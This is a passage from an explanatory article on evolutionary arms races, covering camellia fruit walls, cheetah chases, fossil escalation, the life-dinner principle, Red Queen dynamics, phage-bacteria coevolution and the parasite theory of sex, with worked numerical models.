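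Toju's measurements of individual trees help to close this gap by linking thicker walls to seed survival. Wall thickness also seems to be heritable. The case for an arms race is therefore stronger here than for the newts, where the evidence that predators have shaped the prey is mostly indirect.

The fruit wall takes up almost the whole weight of a fresh fruit, as these averages from four of Toju's sites show.

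| Site | Wall thickness | Fruit weight | Wall weight | Wall's share of the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukagawa | 13.0 mm | 62 g | 56 g | 90% |
| Ohko-rindoh | 19.4 mm | 95 g | 92 g | 97% |
| Shiratani | 19.7 mm | 107 g | 103 g | 96% |
| Kawahara | 21.2 mm | 157 g | 149 g | 95% |

These figures are for fresh fruit and include water, so they are only a rough guide to the material a tree uses. They also leave out the leaves, wood and roots that the tree has to grow, so its commitment share could be small even if a wall makes up 95 per cent of a fruit.

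The escalation may have reached a limit at Kawahara, where the walls are thickest. Trees there with thicker walls kept a larger fraction of their seeds but did not have more surviving seeds in total. They tended to bear fewer fruits, though the trend was weak, and trees with walls of intermediate thickness seemed to do best. At Shiratani and Ohko-rindoh, trees with thicker walls did have more surviving seeds.

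Climate may also affect how far the arms race goes. Camellia fruit walls are generally thicker in the warmer south of Japan, and on Yakushima the weevils drill more successfully at cool, high sites. Females in the south also tend to avoid fruits with thick walls, which gives weevils an alternative to evolving longer snouts.

### Chases on the savannah

Real chases depend on turning as well as speed. In a 2018 study, Alan Wilson and colleagues fitted wild cheetahs, impalas, lions and zebras in Botswana with collars that recorded speed, acceleration and turning. They also took small muscle samples to measure power.

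Cheetahs and impalas were more athletic than lions and zebras on every measure. In each predator-prey pair, the predator's muscle fibres produced about 20 per cent more power than its prey's, and the predator could speed up 37 per cent faster and slow down 72 per cent faster.

The predator needs this advantage because the prey chooses when to turn and the predator can only react. Wilson and colleagues used their measurements to simulate hunts and found that prey were more likely to escape at lower speeds, where they could turn most sharply. An impala running at top speed loses much of its ability to turn, and its path becomes easier to predict.

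An animal running at speed *v* around a curve of radius *r* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. If it can manage at most 7.5 metres per second squared, its tightest turn has a radius of about 48 metres at 19 metres a second and about 13 metres at 10 metres a second.

*Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* describes hunts recorded by small data loggers on wild cheetahs. The fastest cheetah reached 18.94 metres a second, or about 68 kilometres an hour, well below the top speed usually given for cheetahs. The cheetahs first sprinted to close the gap, then slowed down five to eight seconds before the end of the hunt so that they could follow the prey's turns. They also adjusted their tactics to the species they were chasing.

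Wilson, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators*, found that heavier predators can run faster but turn less well. Legs built for speed also move mainly forwards and backwards, which makes them worse at grappling with prey. Selection for catching prey or escaping predators therefore need not keep increasing top speed.

The savannah measurements are good evidence that predators and prey have similar abilities, but weaker evidence of how those abilities evolved. They cover only two predator-prey pairs, and lions and zebras are much heavier than cheetahs and impalas, which could explain some of the difference between the pairs. They also cover only present-day animals, so they cannot show whether the animals' ancestors were slower or how much investment in muscle has risen.

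The pronghorn of North America shows the risk of inferring that history too confidently. It can run at about 100 kilometres an hour, faster than any land animal except the cheetah. A popular explanation is that it evolved this speed to escape *Miracinonyx*, an extinct cat with a cheetah-like body. This assumes that the cat was a specialised sprinter, which it may not have been. According to *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American 'cheetah-like' cat Miracinonyx trumani*, recent studies suggest that it hunted many kinds of prey and could still grapple with them.

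### Escalation in the fossil record

Fossils can show whether defences increased over time, but they seldom show which enemy was responsible. In 1987 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij proposed that enemies in general have driven much of evolution, and that life has become more dangerous over geological time as predators and competitors have grown more powerful. His escalation hypothesis does not require two species to keep adapting to each other. For example, snails may evolve thicker shells because crabs crush them, while crabs may evolve stronger claws mainly because they fight other crabs or defend themselves against fish.

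Shells are useful for testing this idea because they preserve signs of attack. Some predators drill a hole through the shell to reach the animal inside. Others break the shell, and if the animal survives, it repairs the damage and leaves a scar. These scars are more common in snails from about the last 100 million years than in much older ones. Drilled shells have also become more common, though with many rises and falls.

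Scars are hard to interpret because only survivors have them. If crabs attack 200 of 1,000 snails and crush 150, the other 50 heal, and about 6 per cent of the 850 survivors have scars. If thicker shells let 100 of the 200 survive, 11 per cent of the 900 survivors have scars, even though the crabs attacked just as often. An increase in scars can therefore mean more attacks, better defences or both.

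Larger drilling animals make larger holes, so drill holes also indicate the predator's size. In 2017 Adiël Klompmaker and colleagues reported that holes had grown substantially over more than 400 million years, while the drilled prey had stayed about the same size. Predators had therefore become larger relative to their prey. This fits Vermeij's view that predators became more powerful, but would not be expected if drillers and their prey had simply kept growing to match each other. Klompmaker and colleagues suggested that more abundant and nutritious prey, along with attacks on the predators themselves, may have favoured larger drillers.

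A much older set of fossils comes closer to showing that prey respond to attack. In 2025 Russell Bicknell and colleagues described tiny shells of *Lapworthella fasciculata* from South Australian rocks about 517 million years old. Each animal probably carried many of these shells as armour. More than 200 of the shells had holes made by a predator, and the shell walls became thicker as holes became more common.

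This is some of the earliest evidence of prey investing more in defence as attacks increased. But it covers only the prey's side of an arms race, because nobody has identified the predator. More holes could mean that the predator had become better at piercing thick shells, or just that there were more predators. The fossils also do not show what stopped the walls from getting thicker still, or how much of the animal's food went into building them.

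## The life-dinner principle

Dawkins and Krebs argued that prey should usually be ahead of their predators because the prey have more to lose. They took the idea from a fable of Aesop's, in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Their life-dinner principle has four steps:

1. A prey animal that loses an encounter dies, while a predator that loses one misses a meal.
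2. Because the penalties are unequal, selection is stronger on the prey.
3. The lineage under stronger selection adapts faster.
4. Prey therefore tend to stay ahead.

In the original passage, quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *life-dinner principle*, Dawkins and Krebs compare two mutations. They argue that a mutation that makes foxes lose races against rabbits might last longer among foxes than a mutation that makes rabbits lose those races would last among rabbits. A fox that keeps losing will starve, they note, but it may breed first.

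### A lifetime of chases

A single chase matters more to the rabbit than to the fox, but selection acts over whole lifetimes, and a fox takes part in many more chases than a rabbit does. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) used a model in which fitness is proportional to lifespan to test whether unequal penalties lead to unequal selection.

Suppose *P* predators live among *N* prey. Each predator makes *a* attacks a year, and a fraction *q* of them succeed. Prey die from other causes at a rate *m*, so their average lifespan is

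1 / (*m* + *aqP*/*N*).

Predators die from other causes at a rate *M* and from hunger at a rate that rises as they catch less. Their average lifespan is

1 / (*M* + *b*/(*aq*)),

where *b* measures how badly missed meals hurt them.

In an invented example, 10 foxes live among 1,000 rabbits. Each fox attacks 40 rabbits a year and catches a quarter of them. Rabbits die from causes other than foxes at a rate of 0.9 a year, foxes die from causes other than hunger at a rate of 0.2, and *b* is 2. The average rabbit then lives one year and the average fox two and a half. Foxes cause a tenth of rabbit deaths, and hunger causes half of fox deaths.

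A rabbit that cuts its chance of capture by 1 per cent, from 25 to 24.75 per cent, lives 0.1 per cent longer. A fox that improves by the same proportion, from 25 to 25.25 per cent, lives 0.5 per cent longer. Selection is therefore five times stronger on the foxes, even though they risk only a meal in each chase. This is because the average fox chases 100 rabbits in its life, while the average rabbit runs from a fox 0.4 times.

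In this model, a 1 per cent improvement lengthens an animal's life by about 1 per cent of the share of deaths that the interaction causes. Selection is stronger on prey only if

*b* < (*aq*)² × (*P*/*N*) × (*M*/*m*).

In the example, *b* would have to be below 0.22 instead of 2, so foxes would have to cope with missed meals about nine times as well. If foxes were the only cause of rabbit deaths and hunger were the only cause of fox deaths, selection would be equally strong on both species, whatever the value of *b*.

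Foxes also eat other things. Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer argued in 2009 that the balance of selection depends on how many of the prey's deaths the predator causes and how much of the predator's diet the prey makes up. The table adds both factors to the example, with hunger still causing half of fox deaths.

| Share of rabbit deaths due to foxes | Share of foxes' food that is rabbit | Rabbit's gain from a 1% improvement | Fox's gain from a 1% improvement |
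|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.10% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.60% | 0.05% |

A predator with many prey species is under weak selection to beat any one of them, as the life-dinner principle would suggest. For prey with many predators, the strength of selection on a defence depends on how many of those predators it works against. If five predators each cause 10 per cent of a rabbit's deaths, becoming 1 per cent better at escaping one of them brings a gain of 0.1 per cent, while becoming 1 per cent better at escaping all five brings 0.5 per cent. The principle should therefore apply more strongly to general defences, such as speed and alertness, than to resistance to one predator's venom.

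Dawkins himself described the main exception, called the rare-enemy effect, in 1982. Prey are unlikely to evolve much in response to a predator they seldom meet. If the number of rabbits in the example doubles while the foxes stay at 10, foxes cause only about 5 per cent of rabbit deaths. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so this exception may be very common. Selection on the prey is weaker still if predators mostly take sick animals that would soon have died anyway.

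### Does stronger selection put prey ahead?

Strong selection produces fast adaptation only if there is heritable variation to act on. In the standard formula, the change in one generation is the trait's heritability multiplied by how far the successful parents differ from the average. If rabbits that breed are 2 units faster than average but heritability is 0.1, the next generation is 0.2 units faster. If foxes that breed are only 1 unit faster than average but heritability is 0.4, the next generation is 0.4 units faster. Strong selection on prey can itself lower heritability by using up the variation, an objection that McLean and colleagues trace to work by Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr.

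McLean and colleagues also modelled the evolution of running speed in a predator and its prey. The gap between their speeds often became constant while both kept getting faster. Either species could end up ahead, not necessarily the one with shorter generations. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, more than half of attacks succeeded, and in extreme cases nearly all did. Success never fell close to zero in the cases they tried, because predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve. Running faster has no disadvantage in this model, so it can predict which species is ahead but not how much of its resources either will devote to speed.

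Some evidence counts against a general advantage for prey. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which the traits that determine what a species eats typically evolve much faster than the traits that determine what eats it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from patterns in who eats whom, not from measurements of speed or armour.

### Abrams's objection

In 1986 Peter Abrams questioned whether one side's improvement always selects for improvement in the other. As Humphreys and Ruxton summarise his argument in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, prey that evolve better defences may become more numerous, and the predator may then meet enough of them to make up for catching a smaller fraction.

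In the example, each fox attacks 40 rabbits a year and catches 10. Suppose rabbits evolve better defences, so that each fox catches only 5. Foxes starve and become rarer, and rabbits become more common until each fox can attack 80 a year and catch 10 again. A fox that is 1 per cent better at catching rabbits now gains as much extra food as it would have before. So although the rabbits have invested more in escape, selection does not favour more investment in hunting than it did at the start.

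The effect is different if the foxes improve first. Rabbits become scarcer and have more food each, so fewer die of hunger and foxes cause a larger share of the deaths, which strengthens selection for escape. Prey may therefore respond to predators more than predators respond to prey, much as Dawkins and Krebs expected. The reason would be changes in population size, though, and not that a life is worth more than a dinner.

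This result depends on the populations settling at steady numbers, and on an improvement in foxes raising their catch by the same percentage however good the rabbits are at escaping. When populations cycle instead, predators often evolve to catch more as their prey become harder to catch. McLean and colleagues hold both populations at a fixed size, so their model leaves out the changes in population size that Abrams's argument relies on.

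Abrams also doubted that predators are less motivated to win. A predator that catches prey too rarely dies as surely as prey that gets caught, only more slowly. The ecologist Andrew Sih later added that one meal can decide whether a starving predator survives, while a starving prey animal may gain little by escaping.

### Why so many attacks fail

Many predators fail most of the time, which seems to support the idea that prey are ahead in the arms race. Humphreys and Ruxton collected extreme cases. The sea star *Meyenaster gelatinosus* catches fewer than 2 per cent of the moving chitons and snails it targets, and two species of pitcher plant catch only 1 or 2 per cent of visiting insects. Forster's terns catch a fish in 24 per cent of dives. Even lions usually catch fewer than half of the prey they detect.

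However, a low success rate is weak evidence that predators have fallen behind. A pitcher plant, for example, loses almost nothing when an insect walks away. Predators may also give up a chase they could have won, a choice that Humphreys and Ruxton modeled.

In the model, a fleeing animal can take a safe path or a dangerous one, such as a steep slope where both animals might fall. The slope kills the prey with probability *A*, and a pursuing predator catches it there with probability *C*. A predator that follows gets the meal whether the prey is caught or killed by the slope, so its chance of a meal is *A* + *C* − *AC*. It should follow only if that chance, multiplied by the value of the meal, exceeds the expected loss from injury.

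Suppose the prey has a 40 per cent chance of dying on the safe path, *A* is 10 per cent and *C* is 30 per cent. A predator that follows onto the slope has a 37 per cent chance of a meal. If the expected harm from injury equals half the value of the meal, the predator should give up the chase, so the prey cuts its risk of dying from 40 to 10 per cent by taking the slope. Neither species needs to be better adapted than the other. The stakes are still unequal, but they affect how two animals behave in one chase rather than how fast their lineages evolve.

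The predator's caution may also depend on how often it hunts. McLean and colleagues note that a predator takes part in more encounters than any one of its prey, so its small risks add up and it should accept less danger in each encounter.

### Prey that can kill

The stakes are more equal when prey can injure or poison a predator, as the newts can poison garter snakes. Brockhurst and colleagues therefore expect selection on the two sides to be more balanced in such cases. The foraging model in *Predators risk injury too* (2016) suggests that selection can favour bulkier predators and even small defences in prey.

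A dangerous defence can therefore lead to more escalation than a harmless one. Fast prey only deprive predators of food, which they may find elsewhere. Poisonous prey can also kill them, so predators that keep attacking such prey are under strong selection for resistance. But the predators could instead evolve to avoid the prey, which would end the arms race with little further investment by either side.

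### Parasites and cuckoos

The principle usually favours parasites over their hosts. According to Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, a parasite that fails to infect a host dies, while a host that fails to resist generally loses only part of its fitness. If a disease infects a fifth of hosts and reduces each infected host's offspring by 30 per cent, a fully resistant host leaves only about 6 per cent more offspring than average, whereas a parasite that cannot infect any host leaves none. Parasites also tend to have shorter generations than their hosts.

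Brockhurst and colleagues nevertheless consider selection roughly symmetrical in most host-parasite interactions. This is plausible for diseases that are both common and deadly, but less so for mild or rare ones, unless resistance benefits the host for some other reason.

A cuckoo chick tips the host's eggs or young out of the nest soon after it hatches, as a guest on The Naked Scientists' *Crafty cuckoos in coevolution arms race* explains. The host loses its brood and then works hard to feed the cuckoo, which can reduce the host's chances of breeding again. The host therefore loses much more than a predator that misses a dinner, but less than prey that is killed.

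The rare-enemy effect can still leave the cuckoo under stronger selection. Every cuckoo has to get past a host's defences to survive, while many hosts never find a cuckoo's egg in their nest. Hosts that try to throw out foreign eggs may also throw out their own by mistake. Suppose a host that rejects eggs saves 3 chicks when there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest, but loses an average of 0.2 chicks to mistakes when there is not. If *f* is the fraction of nests with a cuckoo's egg, rejecting eggs is worthwhile when

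3*f* > 0.2(1 − *f*), or *f* > 0.0625.

If cuckoos lay in 5 per cent of nests, hosts do better by accepting every egg, even though a cuckoo destroys the whole brood in any nest it uses.

The timing of the loss may also help explain why hosts that are good at spotting cuckoo eggs are so bad at spotting chicks. A host that removes the egg saves its brood. By the time it could recognise the chick, its own young are usually dead, so it can save only the effort of feeding the cuckoo and perhaps the chance to nest again.

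Some cuckoo hosts hardly resist. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes Oliver Krüger's work on the Cape bulbul, a small South African bird in whose nests the Jacobin cuckoo lays its eggs. Fighting back seems to do the bulbul more harm than good, so the arms race has never escalated. Even a large loss does not lead to escalation if the available defences do too much harm or work badly.

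### How much defence is worth

The share of deaths an enemy causes limits how much more an animal can usefully invest in defence against it. If the rabbits in the example escaped every fox, they would live about 11 per cent longer. A rabbit could therefore give up at most 10 per cent of the young it has each year in return for perfect escape. If foxes caused 90 per cent of deaths, perfect escape would make rabbits live ten times as long, and selection could favour giving up almost 90 per cent of each year's young.

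These limits apply only to further investment. Foxes may kill just a tenth of the rabbits because rabbits already invest heavily in escaping, and a rabbit that stopped doing so might soon die.

Other things being equal, selection pushes the side with more at stake in each encounter to invest more. McLean and colleagues accept the life-dinner principle in this limited form, but find that other differences between predators and prey easily outweigh it. Prey are most likely to commit a large share of their resources to defence when one enemy often threatens their lives, few other things kill them, and each further investment makes escape much more likely.

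## The Red Queen

Predators and prey, or parasites and their hosts, may keep evolving in response to each other for as long as both survive. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Species can keep changing in this way without using more resources, although writers often cite the Red Queen as proof that rivals must use more and more to keep up. Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea in 1973 to explain a pattern in extinctions, not in resource use.

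### A constant risk of extinction

Van Valen used fossils to compare how long different groups of organisms had lasted, from single-celled foraminifera to ammonites, reptiles and mammals. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017), he wanted to show that a group's risk of extinction rises with its age. He found instead that age seemed to make no difference. A genus that had existed for 20 million years was about as likely to die out in the next million as one that had just appeared.

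If the risk is constant, an original set of *N*₀ genera dwindles exponentially:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−*at*),

where *a* is the extinction rate. Half the genera die out in a time of 0.69/*a*. If *a* is 0.1 per million years, 1,000 genera fall to 500 in about 7 million years, to 250 in another 7 million, and so on. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the number of survivors falls in a straight line, and Van Valen's graphs looked roughly straight. As Van Valen (1979), in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later put it, the law holds within groups of ecologically similar organisms, and each group has its own rate.

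This was puzzling, because natural selection should adapt lineages to their surroundings, making old ones less likely to die out than new ones. Van Valen suggested that lineages do keep adapting, but that their surroundings get worse about as fast. Much of a species' surroundings consists of other species, which are adapting too. A deer's prospects get worse if wolves become faster, and also if rabbits become better at eating the same grass. No species gains a lasting lead, and any of them may fall behind at any age. In a passage reproduced in Oxfordstrat's *Leigh Van Valen*, Van Valen admitted that he was "not yet comfortable" with this way of looking at the world.

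### The zero-sum assumption

The hypothesis requires one species' gain to be a loss for the others. Van Valen (1980), in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, based this on the limited supply of energy. A forest receives a limited amount of sunlight, and light absorbed by one plant is unavailable to others. Animals, fungi and microbes divide up the energy the plants store. If one species gains control of 6 units of energy, the others together must lose 6, though no single species has to lose much.

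Even when the supply of energy is fixed, the amount organisms waste can vary. In the first section's plant game, the contest for light is zero-sum, yet two short plants turn all 20 units into seed, while two tall plants turn only 12 into seed. Van Valen wrote that two species can easily evolve ways of interfering with each other that leave both with less energy than before, and he compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. But he made this point only in passing, and his hypothesis does not predict that such losses will grow.

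The assumption met objections at the conference where Van Valen presented it. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport pointed out that organisms use only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches them, so in principle they could all gain by capturing more. Van Valen replied that pigments absorb only some wavelengths, that water and other resources run short, and that organisms would already be capturing more light if they could. Maynard Smith thought a roughly constant energy supply could reasonably lead to a constant rate of extinction, but he objected to Van Valen's use of "fitness" to mean control of energy. Geneticists use the term differently, and a species can lose energy to its competitors without any change in which of its members leave the most offspring.

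Van Valen accepted some exceptions, including mass extinctions, new lakes and islands, and the first plants and animals on land. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) went much further in *Reining in the Red Queen*, arguing that species often help each other and so enlarge the supply of resources they compete for. In their simple three-species game, all three species kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. The game cannot show how common such outcomes are in nature, but it does show that competition does not automatically make every species keep evolving.

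### What became of the fossil law

Tests of Van Valen's law have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on individual species of fossil mammals, whereas earlier work had used genera and families. In the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates, the survivorship lines were close to straight. Humans and their extinct relatives seemed to be an exception, with an extinction risk that rose with a species' age, but this group has few species, and researchers may have split it into too many.

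Other groups do not fit, because their extinction risk varied with age. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025) analysed the past 145 million years and found that young species were consistently more likely to die out, especially those less than 4 million years old. They cite similar results for ammonites and bryozoans, and opposite results for trilobites and the eel-like conodonts, whose older species or genera were at greater risk.

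The pattern may also change in a crisis. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that the age of an insect lineage did not affect its extinction risk in stable periods, but that older lineages died out more often in the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports a similar pattern in dinosaurs, with older species at greater risk only in the last 10 million years before the impact.

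One reason for the disagreement is that a mixture of fragile and tough lineages can make age look protective. Suppose 500 genera have a half-life of 2 million years and another 500 have a half-life of 10 million. In the first 2 million years, 31 per cent of the 1,000 die out. After 10 million years, nearly all the survivors are tough, and only 15 per cent of them die out in the next 2 million. The risk has halved although no genus has become tougher. Van Valen knew about this effect, and his simulations also showed that when two groups of equal size have extinction rates that differ by less than about threefold, the mixture is hard to tell from a single group with one rate. A roughly straight line is therefore weak evidence that every lineage in it faced the same risk.

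Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested this explanation on marine animals, whose older genera survive extinction events better than younger ones. Their model gives each genus a fixed toughness when it first appears. At each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, it multiplies that toughness by a random factor representing luck, then removes the lowest-scoring genera, matching the number that actually died out. With one adjustable number, which sets the influence of luck, the model accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in survival. Letting genera become tougher with age hardly improved the model.

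So the law fails for marine genera taken together, which is not very surprising, since they differ ecologically. But this result gives no sign that lineages get better at surviving as they age, which is close to what Van Valen argued. The Red Queen hypothesis could be right even where the law is wrong. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, notes that the hypothesis is compatible with higher extinction among young species, which could occur, for instance, because a new species often lives in only a small area.

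### The Court Jester

The law could also hold even if the hypothesis is wrong. If droughts, ice ages and eruptions struck at random and killed species regardless of their age, the risk of extinction would be constant even if no species had any enemies. A rival view holds that species rarely evolve, split or die out unless the climate or some other part of the physical environment changes. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named it the Court Jester, after the unpredictable fools of medieval courts.

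Barnosky suggested that each view may be right on its own scale, with enemies and competitors mattering most over short periods and small areas, and climate and geology over longer periods and larger ones. *Reconciling taxon senescence* instead links the causes to different stages in a group's history. Groups of species typically spread, reach a peak and then decline, and the paper links competition mainly to the peak and physical change mainly to the final extinction. A competitor may stop a group from spreading, and a change in climate may wipe it out much later.

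Some extinctions clearly have little to do with rivals. According to Kocáková and colleagues, sharks and rays normally lost about 0.02 species per lineage per million years, but the rate peaked at 0.88 around the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. But in a 2013 study of mammals that lived after the impact, Tiago Quental and Charles Marshall found that interactions between species explained the rise and fall of groups better than the physical environment did. Neither kind of evidence is much use for measuring waste. Even if a species died out because its rivals improved, nobody can tell from its fossils what share of its resources it had spent competing with them.

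### Three ways to keep evolving

Brockhurst and colleagues divide Red Queen dynamics into fluctuating, escalatory and chase forms. Only the escalatory form makes organisms invest more in rivalry.

The fluctuating form is the cycle described in the first section, in which a parasite can infect a host only if their types match. Suppose each host meets one parasite, and an infected host leaves half as many offspring as a healthy one. If 80 per cent of the parasites match host type A and the rest match type B, the average A host leaves 60 per cent as many offspring as a healthy host, and the average B host leaves 90 per cent. B therefore spreads until the parasites that match it multiply. An A host still needs the same resources to grow after a thousand such cycles as it did at the start.

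In the escalatory form, as with the cheetahs and impalas in the first section, the outcome depends on which side has more of a trait. Suppose a predator and its prey each gain one unit of speed at every step, and each unit uses 2 per cent of an animal's resources. After 20 steps, the predator catches prey as often as before, but both animals use 40 per cent of their resources for speed.

In the chase form, as in the fluctuating one, the enemy has to match its victim, but many genes affect the traits and the victim can escape in many directions. Cuckoos that lay eggs like those of their hosts are a likely example. A host whose eggs have a new pattern of spots can pick out the cuckoo's eggs, and selection then favours cuckoos whose eggs match it. The host's eggs may change colour, then spots, then shade, but a new pattern need not take more pigment than the old one.

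| Form | What decides an encounter | What happens over time | Investment in rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | whether the two types match | rare types become common and then rare again | need not rise |
| Escalatory | which side has more of a trait | both sides' traits increase | rises |
| Chase | how closely several traits match | victims evolve new traits and enemies copy them | need not rise |

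Rapid evolution is therefore not evidence of escalation. Genetic evidence can also be ambiguous, because new gene versions keep spreading through the whole population in both the escalatory and the chase forms. To find out whether the animals have come to devote more resources to the traits involved, biologists have to measure those traits and the resources they use.

A single pair of species can also show more than one form, as wild flax and a rust fungus that infects it do. Flax populations with strong resistance tend to live alongside very infectious rust, as they would if an arms race had gone further in some places than in others. Within one population, however, the types of flax and rust fluctuate over a few years. Escalation may also reverse if a trait becomes too much of a burden. Brockhurst and colleagues find signs of this in wild parsnip's chemical defences against webworms.

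### An arms race between bacteria and viruses

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them (phages) evolve fast enough for biologists to watch these forms of coevolution develop. Researchers freeze samples during an experiment and later mix bacteria from one date with phages from another. In an arms race, later phages infect more of the bacteria from every date. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains that under fluctuating selection, phages do best against bacteria from the recent past and worse against older ones, because they lose the ability to infect types that have become rare.

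In early experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the arms races between bacteria and phages soon stopped. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes races that lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle means that the bacteria evolve a new resistance and the phages then evolve the ability to overcome it. The races ended when the bacteria changed the surface molecules to which the phages attach in a way that the phages could not match.

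*Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium common in soil and on plants, and a phage called Φ2 coevolved for longer. In short experiments, the bacteria became resistant to more and more phages, and the phages could infect more and more bacteria. In 2011 Alex Hall and colleagues followed the same pair through 60 rounds of growth, or about 400 bacterial generations, moving a small sample to fresh broth each time. Resistance and infectivity rose at first, then levelled off at intermediate values. Both the bacteria and the phages kept evolving, with different types replacing one another, but the range of opponents they could resist or infect stopped growing.

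The populations had not run out of useful mutations. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that some of them contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage. Hall and colleagues concluded that such broad abilities had become too much of a burden. For example, if full resistance makes a bacterium leave 30 per cent fewer descendants, and phages kill only 20 per cent of its less resistant neighbours, the neighbours will replace it. The experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that an arms race can turn into a fluctuating contest, though it involved only one pair of microbes in a test tube.

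The same bacteria and phages behaved differently in soil. In 2011, Pedro Gómez and Angus Buckling found that the bacteria were more resistant to phages from their own time than to phages from the past or the future. Neither bacterial resistance nor phage infectivity rose steadily, as both do in broth. Soil has fewer nutrients, which probably makes resistance a heavier burden, so selection favours specialised defences from the start.

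Results from living plants are similar. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which researchers collected phages monthly for six months from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The phages infected current or recent bacteria best and older ones less well. Rich laboratory broth may therefore make escalation look more common than it is in nature.

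Later experiments have looked for other conditions that slow the race. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports that repeatedly moving the same bacteria and phages between rich and poor food held back escalation. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (2022), researchers grew the bacteria with either one or two types of Φ2. The average chance that a phage could infect a bacterium rose from 0.05 per cent for phages from day 4 to 0.4 per cent for those from day 8 and 1.5 per cent for those from day 12. The bacteria became more resistant over time to a single type of phage but not to both types together, perhaps because no one mutation protected them from both.

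Like the snakes' resistance to newt poison, this thirtyfold rise in infectivity may not have required many more resources. A phage may need only a slightly different tail protein to attach to a new bacterium.

### Water fleas from the bottom of a pond

Biologists have frozen samples of few natural populations, but the mud in some ponds preserves past generations nearly as well. The eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a crustacean a few millimetres long, can lie dormant for decades, and so can the spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects it. Accumulating mud buries both in layers from successive years.

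In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues hatched water fleas from different layers of sediment in a Belgian pond and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, an older one and a younger one. Parasites from the same layer were the most infectious on average. This suggests that the parasites adapted to the water fleas of their own time within a few years, then lost that advantage as the water fleas changed. If the parasites had simply become better at infecting all water fleas, those from younger layers should have been the most infectious. The same pattern appeared in a model in which parasites adapt to whichever hosts are common, giving rare hosts an advantage.

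Which parasites could infect which hosts fluctuated, but over the years the parasites became steadily more harmful to the water fleas they infected, and greater harm went with greater parasite reproduction. The experiment did not measure what share of its resources either side devoted to the contest, and each layer of mud mixes several years together, which could hide faster changes. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that Red Queen dynamics occur outside the laboratory and that infectivity need not keep rising.

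### Parasites and the evolution of sex

Fluctuating selection may also help explain why so many animals and plants reproduce sexually. About half of a sexual female's offspring are usually sons, which bear no young. An asexual female copies herself without mating, so she has only daughters and her line can grow twice as fast. If one female in a hundred is asexual and nothing else differs, asexual females will be the majority after seven generations.

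Around 1980, W. D. Hamilton helped develop the theory that parasites prevent this takeover. Asexual offspring are nearly identical, so a successful clone becomes a large target for any parasite that can infect it. Sexual females have varied offspring, some of which carry rare combinations of genes that make them harder for current parasites to infect. Van Valen's original hypothesis was about the extinction of species, but many biologists now use "the Red Queen" mainly to mean the parasite theory of sex.

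Parasites have to be very damaging for the theory to work on its own. Let *v* be the fraction of her offspring that an infected female loses, and suppose the parasite infects a fraction *i* of the clone and a fraction *j* of the sexual females. Sexual females do better than the clone only if

2(1 − *vi*) < 1 − *vj*.

If infected females lose 80 per cent of their offspring and the parasite infects 10 per cent of the sexual females, it has to infect more than two thirds of the clone to stop the clone from outcompeting them. If *v*, the fraction of offspring that infected females lose, is below a half, the clone outcompetes the sexual females even when the parasite infects every clonal female and no sexual ones.

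Levi Morran and colleagues tested the theory in 2011 with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise their own eggs or mate with a male. For 30 generations, the researchers exposed populations to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill worms that eat it. Some populations received dead bacteria, and others received a live strain that the researchers renewed from the same stock each time so that it could not evolve. In a third treatment, they collected bacteria from worms that had just died and used them to infect the next generation, which let the bacteria adapt to the worms.

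At first, about 20 per cent of reproduction in these populations involved mating. With either kind of live bacteria, the rate soon rose to more than 70 per cent. It then fell where the bacteria could not evolve, but stayed high where they could. Morran and colleagues also used worms with mutations that made them always fertilise themselves or always mate. When exposed to evolving bacteria, all the self-fertilising populations died out within 20 generations, while those that always mated survived.

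This experiment shows how fluctuating selection can raise investment without causing a runaway. About half the offspring of a mating are male, so as mating rose from 20 to 70 per cent of reproduction, males must have risen from about 10 to 35 per cent of the worms. Males lay no eggs, so this increase used substantial resources. But the proportion of males cannot keep growing with each round of adaptation, because it cannot exceed about half, even when all the worms reproduce by mating. An evolving enemy can maintain such investment for a very long time without continually increasing it.

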